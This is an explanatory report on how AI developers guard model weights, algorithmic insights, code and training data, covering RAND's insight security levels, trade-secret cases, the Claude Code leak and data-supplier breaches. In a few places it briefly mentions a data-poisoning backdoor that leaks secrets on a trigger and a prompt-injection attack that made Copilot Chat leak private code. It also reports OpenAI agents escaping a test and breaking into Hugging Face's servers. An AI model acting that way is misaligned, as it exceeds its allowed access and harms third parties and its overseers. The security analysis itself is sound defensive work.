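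The group used the model, and the report doesn't suggest that it obtained the weights. RAND's security levels concern theft of the weights, so a developer could in principle meet a high level and still be exposed to this kind of use. But Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do, so a few weeks of use may be almost as valuable to an attacker as a copy. The developer can at least cut off access once it notices, which it can't do with a stolen copy.

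Contractors need access to test models or rate their answers, so the practical remedy is to narrow that access. A developer can give each contractor a separate login that expires quickly, accept it only from approved machines, and monitor for unusual use. It also shouldn't rely on an address being hard to guess.

### Teece's argument about who profits

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece tried to explain why inventors so often lose out to imitators. An invention makes money only when combined with other things, such as factories, a sales network or repair services, which he called complementary assets. If the law or the nature of the technology makes an invention hard to copy, the inventor can take time to buy or rent these assets and still keep much of the profit. If the invention is easy to copy, several companies soon offer the product and its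 price falls. The profit then goes to whoever owns the hard-to-obtain complementary assets that everyone needs.

Teece's best-known example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the early 1970s despite having little experience in medical equipment. Competitors such as General Electric, which already had the sales and service network hospitals relied on, copied the scanner and overtook EMI within about six years, and two years later EMI had left the business.

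A supplier's bargaining power depends partly on the kind of asset the inventor needs. Teece called an asset generic if it needs no adjustment to the invention, and specialised if the asset and the invention have to fit each other. An inventor can rent generic assets from many suppliers, so no single supplier can take much of the profit. Owners of scarce specialised assets have more bargaining power. Teece advised inventors who need such assets to own them if they could afford to, and otherwise to find a partner, but warned that the partner could become an imitator.

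For AI, the obvious complementary assets are computing power and a way to reach customers. When computing power is scarce, it can be expensive for a developer. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but about $5 billion of short-term computing contracts helped turn the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The owners of spare chips could charge a lot because Anthropic needed the chips immediately.

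The long-term contracts also put much of the risk on the developer. Anthropic's computing commitments total $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers who pay by use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If a rival copied Claude's abilities and sold them at half the price, Anthropic would lose revenue quickly but still owe the minimum payments.

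The deals between Apple and Google fit Teece's theory surprisingly well. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to court documents from the US government's antitrust case. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple pays Google roughly $1 billion a year for Gemini. Access to Apple's customers therefore cost about twenty times as much as one of the world's best models, though the comparison is rough because the deals cover different things and search advertising is extremely profitable.

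Other evidence favours the developers. Zinner reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. Anthropic also treats chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as a single pool and moves work between them. In Teece's terms, it is trying to make computing power generic, though the software for this took years to build. Similarly, OpenAI has gone from using Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider to having a choice of several.

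Investors also expect developers to keep much of the profit. Fortune (2026) gave Anthropic's most recent valuation as $965 billion in June, which would make little sense if its suppliers were going to take nearly all the profit. Amazon's investment in Anthropic was worth $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Amazon's accounts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that this is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Amazon could make that investment partly because it had the computing power and money that Anthropic needed. But most of the investment's value depends on Anthropic continuing to earn its own profits, so it isn't evidence that hosting alone captures those profits.

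Teece seems right that scarce assets give their owners bargaining power, but his argument doesn't yet show that compute owners will end up with most of the profit. His prediction depends on imitation being easy, and weights are fairly hard to copy. Customers have also been willing to pay for the newest models. If competitors can match those models within a few months without copying the weights, the compute owners' position will look much stronger.

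### Should a developer own the whole chain?

Google comes closest to owning its whole supply chain. It designs accelerators, operates data centres, develops Gemini, and distributes it through its search engine and Android phones. It can train a secret model without telling an outside cloud company how many chips it needs, and no cloud supplier can put a rival ahead of it. Google can also design its chips and models to suit each other without showing the plans to many other companies, although Broadcom and TSMC still see part of the chip design.

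But ownership doesn't remove the insider problem. A company that does everything itself has more employees with some access to the system, and a flaw in its own chip or cloud software could expose all its models at once. Google also sells competitors access to its technology. It rents chips to Anthropic, which it partly owns, and supplies Gemini to Apple, so it earns money even when customers prefer a competitor's model or phone.

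For a younger developer the main obstacle is cost. Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a breach of the agreement, and chips bought today may be out of date before the debt is repaid. Renting lets the developer switch when a better chip appears, unless it has signed a long minimum commitment. Renting also leaves the supplier with part of the loss if demand falls.

Anthropic Direct is a compromise that gives Anthropic more say over who operates the machines, while other companies still own most of them. A developer could go further for a small part of its work by owning a secure site for its most valuable weights and unreleased models. It could then rent capacity for everything it already sells. The secure site would be expensive per chip, but it wouldn't have to grow as the developer won more customers.

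## Can algorithms and code be kept secret?

A cap on outgoing data can protect a terabyte of weights, but it can't stop an engineer from explaining a training technique in conversation. To protect algorithms and code, developers also have to control who knows what, and where those people may work, talk and write things down.

The most detailed public plan for protecting algorithmic insights comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in a study RAND published in July 2026. They extended RAND's five security levels for model weights to cover these insights, and left each developer to decide which ones deserve protection.

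### How RAND rated the attacks

The study draws on twenty experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

Participants answered yes or no to whether an attacker of a given class could use each method and whether defenders could counter it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added up the answers, converted the totals to a five-point scale, and compared the attack and defence scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

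The list has 44 methods of attack. RAND carried over 38 from its study of weights and added six:

- Former employees can pass on what they remember, sometimes without realising that it is secret.
- A spy can steer a friendly conversation, perhaps at a conference, towards an employer's unpublished work.
- Someone can read a researcher's screen over their shoulder.
- An attacker outside the building can use a telescope, a drone or a directional microphone.
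- An attacker who gets inside briefly can leave a recording device. The Soviet Union managed this without entering at all in 1945, by giving the US embassy in Moscow a carved plaque with a listening device in it, which US intelligence found only in 1952.
- An attacker can plant material in the training data so that the finished model copies secrets to a less secure place when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date.

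The first five collect what people remember, say or display. The experts consistently gave these human channels the highest priority, along with bribery and spies who apply for jobs. They also worried about honest employees who reveal too much in a talk or over dinner.

They rated several attacks as feasible even for an amateur, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and publishing malicious software packages. AI developers use a lot of free code from the internet. An attacker can publish a harmful package under the same name as one a company uses internally, and the company's tools may then download the harmful one. This requires no break-in and little money. Tampering with hardware is much harder for amateurs and ordinary professional hackers because it requires physical access or a connection to the manufacturer.

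AI tools can also leak secrets within a company. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may suggest a secret method to an engineer who has no permission to see it. In 2025 researchers used prompt injection to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code from private repositories.

### The limits of twenty opinions

RAND's scores measure how many experts thought an attack was possible. If eighteen of twenty say an amateur could exploit an exposed password, the attack gets a high score, but that doesn't mean amateurs succeed 90% of the time, or that anyone has tried the attack on an AI developer. Nobody tested the recommended defences against real attackers, and RAND did not estimate how much damage the loss of any particular insight would do.

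Only one participant was listed as an AI research expert, so the panel was better placed to judge how spies work than how much the defences would slow researchers down. The ratings also predate the models that made Anthropic worry about hacking in 2026, so they may understate what an amateur can now do with technical attacks.

The finding about human channels seems likely to hold for longer, because it depends on how researchers share ideas. Known cases of theft support it only modestly, because employees who copy files leave logs and sometimes get caught, while someone who overhears a good idea usually leaves no trace.

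### The five insight levels

The insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Like those levels, they are cumulative, and each also includes the measures for weights at the same level. A developer can still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds | Effect on daily work |
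| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Software that watches important computers for intrusions | Very small |
| ISL2 | Informal need-to-know sharing, encrypted drives, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, limits on copying text and taking screenshots | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, travel rules, a duty to report relationships | Large |
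| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, vetted staff, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site | Changes how the whole organisation works |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which are mostly good practice for any company with valuable research. They disagreed about the physical defences at the higher levels. Most experts from intelligence agencies considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against a state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money.

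### Dividing up the knowledge

RAND's central recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the parts of the secret knowledge they need for their work. At ISL2, this is just a habit of not telling everyone everything. ISL3 adds named compartments with access lists, codewords and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, encryption and the computers' operating systems keep the compartments apart, so an administrator in one can't open files in another. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

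Suppose a laboratory has three secrets and 300 researchers, and each researcher has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking whatever they know. If everyone knows everything, the laboratory has a 26% chance of losing all three secrets in a year. If it divides the researchers into three teams of 100, each with one secret, the chance of losing all three falls to about 0.1%. The chance of losing at least one is still 26%, because compartments limit how much one leak reveals without making anyone less likely to leak. A coordinated spying operation would do better than these figures, because its leaks wouldn't be independent.

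Keeping teams' work separate hinders research, which often depends on combining ideas. The people designing an architecture may need to know how colleagues cleaned the data before they can explain why a model fails. One team may also spend weeks on an experiment that another team has already tried without success. A research assistant, human or AI, that can read every repository would undo the separation.

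According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts who wanted strict measures and those who worried about the expense mostly agreed that the threat was real and that the measures would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the measures were worth it, which depends on how valuable a particular insight is and how long it would stay secret without them.

### What a thief needs besides the idea

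A stolen method can be reused for each new model, but how much it helps depends on the thief's resources. Suppose the method halves the computing power a training run needs. A company planning a $1 billion run saves $500 million, and saves again on the next run. A group that can afford only $1 million of computing gets the equivalent of a $2 million run, still far less than a leading model requires.

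DeepSeek illustrates how methods and hardware work together, wherever the methods came from. RAND cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as competitive with leading US models on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts have estimated that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware.

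Using a stolen recipe also takes skill. A document may list the settings that worked but not the reasons they worked or the alternatives that failed. A thief with different chips or data has to adapt the recipe, and may need engineers almost as good as the ones who wrote it.

Techniques for improving a finished model are often cheap, and a small team could apply them to an open-weight model. RAND suggests these techniques may deserve particular attention because they could put dangerous abilities within reach of people who could never train a large model.

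### Linwei Ding's 14,000 pages

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. Reuters reported that Ding had secretly been working for two Chinese companies, and that each espionage count carries up to fifteen years in prison.

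Between May 2022 and April 2023, according to TechSpot, Ding moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account. They covered Google's TPU and GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of the chips work together. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's full count as over 1,000 files and roughly 14,000 pages, with 105 documents at the core of the case.

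According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. RAND's limits on copying text at ISL3 target this kind of theft. The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was there when he was in China.

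Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He would still have needed chips, a data centre and a large engineering team. Prosecutors find documents easier to deal with than memories. In Ding's case, they could count the files, date each upload and show the pages to a jury. They would have had far less evidence if he had memorised the most important ideas instead.

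### xAI's departing engineers

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model after selling about $7 million of his xAI shares. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor while xAI tried to recover the material.

In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain source code and knowledge about running data centres. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, as opposed to the people it had hired. xAI amended the complaint and lost again in June. A former employer may be able to show that an engineer took files, but it rarely has evidence of what happened at the new employer.

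Companies can reduce the risk before anyone leaves. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise monitoring important employees more closely if they are interviewing elsewhere or selling their shares. When someone leaves, they recommend checking logs and asking for a sworn statement that the person has taken nothing. The new employer should ask for a similar promise, which protects it from accusations like xAI's. Employees still keep what they have learned, and an engineer who feels watched may leave sooner.

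### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, one of its main products. Claude Code is a program that runs on a customer's computer and lets Claude read files, write software and run commands. Anthropic distributes it in a compressed form that is hard to read, but version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. Outsiders used it to recover about 512,000 lines of code.

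Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said no customer data or passwords were exposed, and the package didn't contain Claude's weights. But the code revealed unreleased features and how Anthropic gets a model to plan, use tools and manage a long task. RAND counts such techniques as insights too.

Copies spread across GitHub within hours. Anthropic sent a copyright notice, and GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories, many of them unrelated to the leak. Anthropic then narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 copies. Meanwhile, a programmer used AI tools to rewrite the program in another language. Since copyright protects only a program's text, a genuine rewrite is much harder to remove than a copy. AI has made such rewrites fast enough that a developer can lose control of a leaked design in a day.

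The public needed only to download the product, and no spy or disloyal employee was involved. RAND's experts thought even an amateur could exploit configuration mistakes like this one. An automatic check for source maps before each release would cost very little compared with any defence at ISL4.

### California's ban on non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause forbids an employee from joining or starting a competing business for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court rejected an exception for narrow restrictions, and since 2024 the ban has expressly covered agreements signed in other states. The main exceptions are for owners who sell a business or leave a partnership.

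This matters a lot for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google are in the San Francisco area. Employers there can enforce confidentiality agreements and sue over stolen files, but they can't bar a researcher from working for a competitor for a year merely because of what the researcher knows. Courts in some other states have blocked people from taking new jobs, on the theory that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets, but a California appeals court rejected that theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). The order against Li was possible because xAI alleged that he had copied files.

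Other places give employers more power to stop departing staff from joining competitors. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had non-compete clauses of up to a year for some staff in the UK. Chinese law allows up to two years for senior staff and others with access to secrets, if the employer pays them during that time. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck the rule down and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

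### Does mobility help innovation?

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers carried knowledge from one company to the next. Each company lost some secrets but could hire people who knew those of other companies.

Later studies support parts of this argument. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved at similar rates to those in Silicon Valley, as one would expect if the law mattered. But workers in other Californian industries didn't move unusually often, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

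Michigan is a better test because it started allowing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when legislators repealed an old antitrust statute. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors' mobility fell by about 8% relative to states that didn't change their laws. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) used changes in many states between 1991 and 2014 to estimate that a typical move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16–19% over the next ten years.

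Employers reasonably reply that a company may invest less in research if its staff can take the results to a rival. Jessica Jeffers found that when non-competes became easier to enforce, knowledge-intensive companies invested more, but fewer people started new companies. The evidence as a whole favours mobility, at least for innovation across an industry. But patents are a poor measure of progress at AI laboratories, which keep many of their methods secret, and none of these studies weighs the benefits of mobility against the risk of a dangerous technique spreading.

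### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer's systems are safe. In autumn 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

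In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

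That reason is plausible, since figures on how a leading laboratory divides its computing power would save a rival some expensive experiments. But readers also lose important information. METR could freely publish its main conclusion, that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Without that analysis, outsiders have trouble judging whether the acceleration will continue.

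METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It also disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

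Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the general approach, arguing that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report, which lawmakers could in principle read without making it public.

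Giving outside evaluators deep access conflicts with compartmentalisation. To judge how fast a company is progressing, evaluators have to look at its data, training methods and computing power together, which strict compartments are meant to prevent. A small outside team with such a broad view would be an attractive target for spies. The company can make evaluators work on its own machines and follow its security rules, but limiting them to one compartment would weaken the evaluation.

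### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three employees. The company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

After OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term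 interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They denied being the source of a leak to the press and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them outside the company. More broadly, they worried that former colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts, because nobody could tell where the limits were.

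OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It said its investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few specifics and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule by sharing something for good reasons, and a company can enforce a real rule in a way that frightens others into silence. The details that would settle the matter are confidential. Written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator, and who approves it, would make such a dispute less likely. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers as early as ISL2. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026)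 reports that at the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers.

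## How is training data protected from suppliers and rivals?

A developer can limit which of its own staff learn about a project, but to buy training data it has to tell an outside company what it wants, and that company may also work for its competitors. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market for specialised training data. Mercor, one of the best-known suppliers, sells to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

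### Which data is worth hiding

Most web text is public, so the secret is how developers choose and clean it. In 2024 Hugging Face published FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens, and then a smaller selection of pages that a classifier had rated as educational. A small model trained on the selection scored 37% on a broad knowledge test, against 33% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb text. On school science questions it scored 57% against 46%. Both collections came from the same public copy of the web, so the gain came from choosing better pages. Hugging Face published its method, but a developer with a better one has a good reason to keep it secret.

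Expert-written answers are expensive because experts charge high rates. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor's co-founder said the company pays them up to $200 an hour. Developers also commission grading rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. For a question about a new prescription, a rubric might require a warning about other drugs the patient takes. A rubric may be more valuable than an expert-written answer because it can be used to score any number of new attempts, and it is short enough to copy by hand.

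Practice environments are simulated workplaces where AI agents learn by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe, for example, a copy of Excel in which a model has to build a table. An automatic grader checks the result, and training reinforces what the model did in successful attempts. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a detailed copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000.

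Records of user conversations show what people ask for and where the model's answers fall short. A rival can't order these records from a supplier, but privacy law and promises to customers limit what the developer can do with them. A court can also order the developer to hand them over. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news publishers that were suing it over copyright.

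### What an order reveals

A supplier can often tell from a customer's data requests which skills the customer's next model will have. For example, the newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that the Chinese company Tencent prepared a request for American data companies, covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

Repeat orders reveal more because, according to Dagher, developers test the model, find what it still can't do, and order data to fill the gap. Task difficulty is also informative. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want tasks the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, since it learns nothing from a task it always fails. One of them might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A supplier that knows which tasks a customer rejected as too easy or too hard can therefore estimate the abilities of an unreleased model.

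Contractors need some of this information to do their work, and suppliers don't always guard it well. In June 2025, *Business Insider* found that Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, kept instructions for confidential projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of these documents described weaknesses Google had found in its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should help fix them.

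A supplier still doesn't see the whole training process. A founder of one supplier told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say whether customers used its environments for trial-and-error training or to produce examples for the model to imitate.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. The shares were non-voting, but Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence unit and stayed on Scale's board (Nguyen, 2025, *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*). So a director of Scale, which received orders from other developers, was now leading research at one of their competitors.

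Google had planned to pay Scale $200 million that year, but Reuters reported that it was talking to Scale's competitors and planning to leave (Ha, 2025, *Google reportedly plans to cut ties with Scale AI*). OpenAI's finance chief first said that OpenAI would stay because it wanted a variety of suppliers (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. Its departure is weak evidence of alarm about Meta, because OpenAI said it had decided to leave long before Meta's deal with Scale (Johnivan, 2025, *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta*). Scale had also supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

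Scale promised not to share other customers' confidential information with Meta, but customers had no good way to check whether it kept the promise. *OpenAI drops Scale AI as a data provider following Meta deal* reports that some of Scale's competitors said developers were approaching them in search of "neutral" partners. ARI's policy paper *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about foreign investors, who could gain access to valuable data by buying into an American supplier.

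### The breach at Mercor

Mercor lost data in spring 2026 because attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a free third-party program that lets other software send requests to many companies' AI models in a single format. The attackers used a maintainer's stolen login to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for roughly 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

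Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). The hackers then posted Slack data, ticketing information and videos said to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Social Media Today. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a class action affecting more than 40,000 people.

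It is much less clear whether the attackers obtained developers' training methods. Work chats and project tickets could easily contain instructions from customers, and early reports suggested that valuable methods had leaked. But TechRepublic noted that Mercor hadn't confirmed the full scope of the breach, and no developer appears to have publicly said which of its projects the attackers saw.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach* reports that OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether its proprietary data had been exposed, and said that its users' data was unaffected. Anthropic also investigated. By July, Mercor had lost Meta as a customer but still had OpenAI and Anthropic.

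The breach did little lasting damage to Mercor's business. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on fundraising documents obtained by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 91% of it from model developers. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice its value before the breach, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion*. Either little of value leaked, or developers couldn't easily replace Mercor. Dagher makes a good case for the second explanation. Few suppliers know how to manage thousands of experts and check their work, and bad data can ruin an expensive training run.

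### American data for Chinese developers

On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models".

The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. These companies use Chinese models and aren't data suppliers, so their records are unlikely to contain much about data sales. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted developers and security executives. The public evidence for the finding comes mainly from journalists and the suppliers themselves.

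The most quoted figure is Forbes' rough estimate that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two data entrepreneurs, who relied on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that the estimate covers data services in general, with no separate figure for practice environments. The sum is still large enough to matter. For comparison, Anthropic alone had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments.

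Suppliers' business with Chinese customers varies a lot. AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from them, according to Roko's Basilisk, while Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories. By early December, Mercor's chief executive put the share below 1% and denied helping customers copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. He was responding to criticism from the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI. Mercor nevertheless plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win more Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

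Sources disagree about how much the purchases help. Dagher cites a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that environments from the supplier Surge AI "played a huge part" in improving models from Moonshot and Z.ai. But *The data industry is still immature* reports that Chinese researchers find bought data fairly poor and usually prefer to build their own, with help from internal annotation teams at ByteDance and Alibaba. Both accounts could be true if laboratories buy only what they can't yet make well.

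These sales are generally legal. A US Justice Department rule restricts sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China but excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, such as most simulated workplaces. Dagher wants the government to ban sales of custom data to listed Chinese developers and make suppliers check who owns their other customers. He thinks this would be easier to enforce than controls on access to AI models, because data companies have only a few large customers, but concedes that some data would still get through. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, describes the pressure on suppliers as a sign of American nervousness. China's commerce ministry has itself reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) about similar limits on exports of their important training data.

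An American developer faces the risk that a supplier will resell its files, and also that the supplier will use what it learned to help other customers. A contract can forbid resale, but it can't easily stop a supplier that has spent a year learning to write good tasks for one customer from writing better ones for the next.

### The price of separate suppliers

Developers can divide orders among suppliers, pay for exclusive rights, or make the data themselves. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

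Suppose a developer needs 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, covering four skills, and ten detailed workplace replicas at $300,000 each. If those are non-exclusive prices, its options look roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Cost | What one breach exposes | What a supplier learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared supplier | $13 million | Everything | The whole plan |
| Four suppliers, one skill each | $13 million, plus extra management | About a quarter | One skill in detail |
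| Four suppliers, each with a mix and its own replicas | $22 million | About a quarter of the tasks | A sample of every skill |
| One exclusive supplier | $52–65 million | Everything | The whole plan, but it can't resell the data |

Dividing the work by skill looks like the best value, because it hides the overall plan and avoids paying for the same replicas four times. But the extra management could be expensive, since people in the industry described quality control as their main bottleneck. Exclusivity prevents resale but doesn't make a supplier harder to hack, so it probably suits only the few tasks that would help a rival most.

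Splitting an order among suppliers, like compartmentalizing information inside a company, limits what one breach exposes but doesn't make a breach less likely. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers use the same software. For example, the malicious LiteLLM versions could have hit several suppliers on the same day.

In-house production keeps the plan inside the company, and Barber and Denain list confidentiality among the reasons developers are doing more of it. It also avoids the supplier's margin. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that rate, the experts for the $13 million order would cost about $9 million, before the developer pays its own managers and engineers. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, developers have outsourced much of the website copying because the work can be slow.

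Data made inside a company can still reach people who shouldn't see it. In April 2026 Meta began recording its employees' workplace activity in detail to train its AI systems. It paused the programme in June after the data became visible across the company, TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reports.

### Hidden marks

A developer can also plant marks in its data that show where a leak came from. The idea is much older than AI. In *Feist v. Rural*, Rural had added made-up entries to its telephone directory to catch copiers, and four of those entries turned up in Feist's directory.

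A developer with several suppliers can give each one a slightly different version of a guideline, then trace a leaked copy to the supplier that received it. If the guideline has ten places where either of two wordings would do, the developer can tell 1,024 copies apart. However, two suppliers could find the differences by comparing their copies, and the method works only if the developer sees the leaked document.

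A rival is more likely to train on stolen data than to publish it, so the mark would have to be detectable in the rival's model. Meeus and colleagues tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They inserted invented sentences into books, trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on the books, and checked whether it assigned those sentences a higher probability than similar ones it had not been trained on. Medium-length sentences repeated 100 times were not detectable. Longer ones repeated 1,000 times were, but the test ranked a planted sentence above an unused one only about 75% of the time. Larger models memorise more, which should make detection easier. But ordinary data cleaning removes repeated text, and a rival that suspects planted sentences can look for them.

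### Recovering data from a finished model

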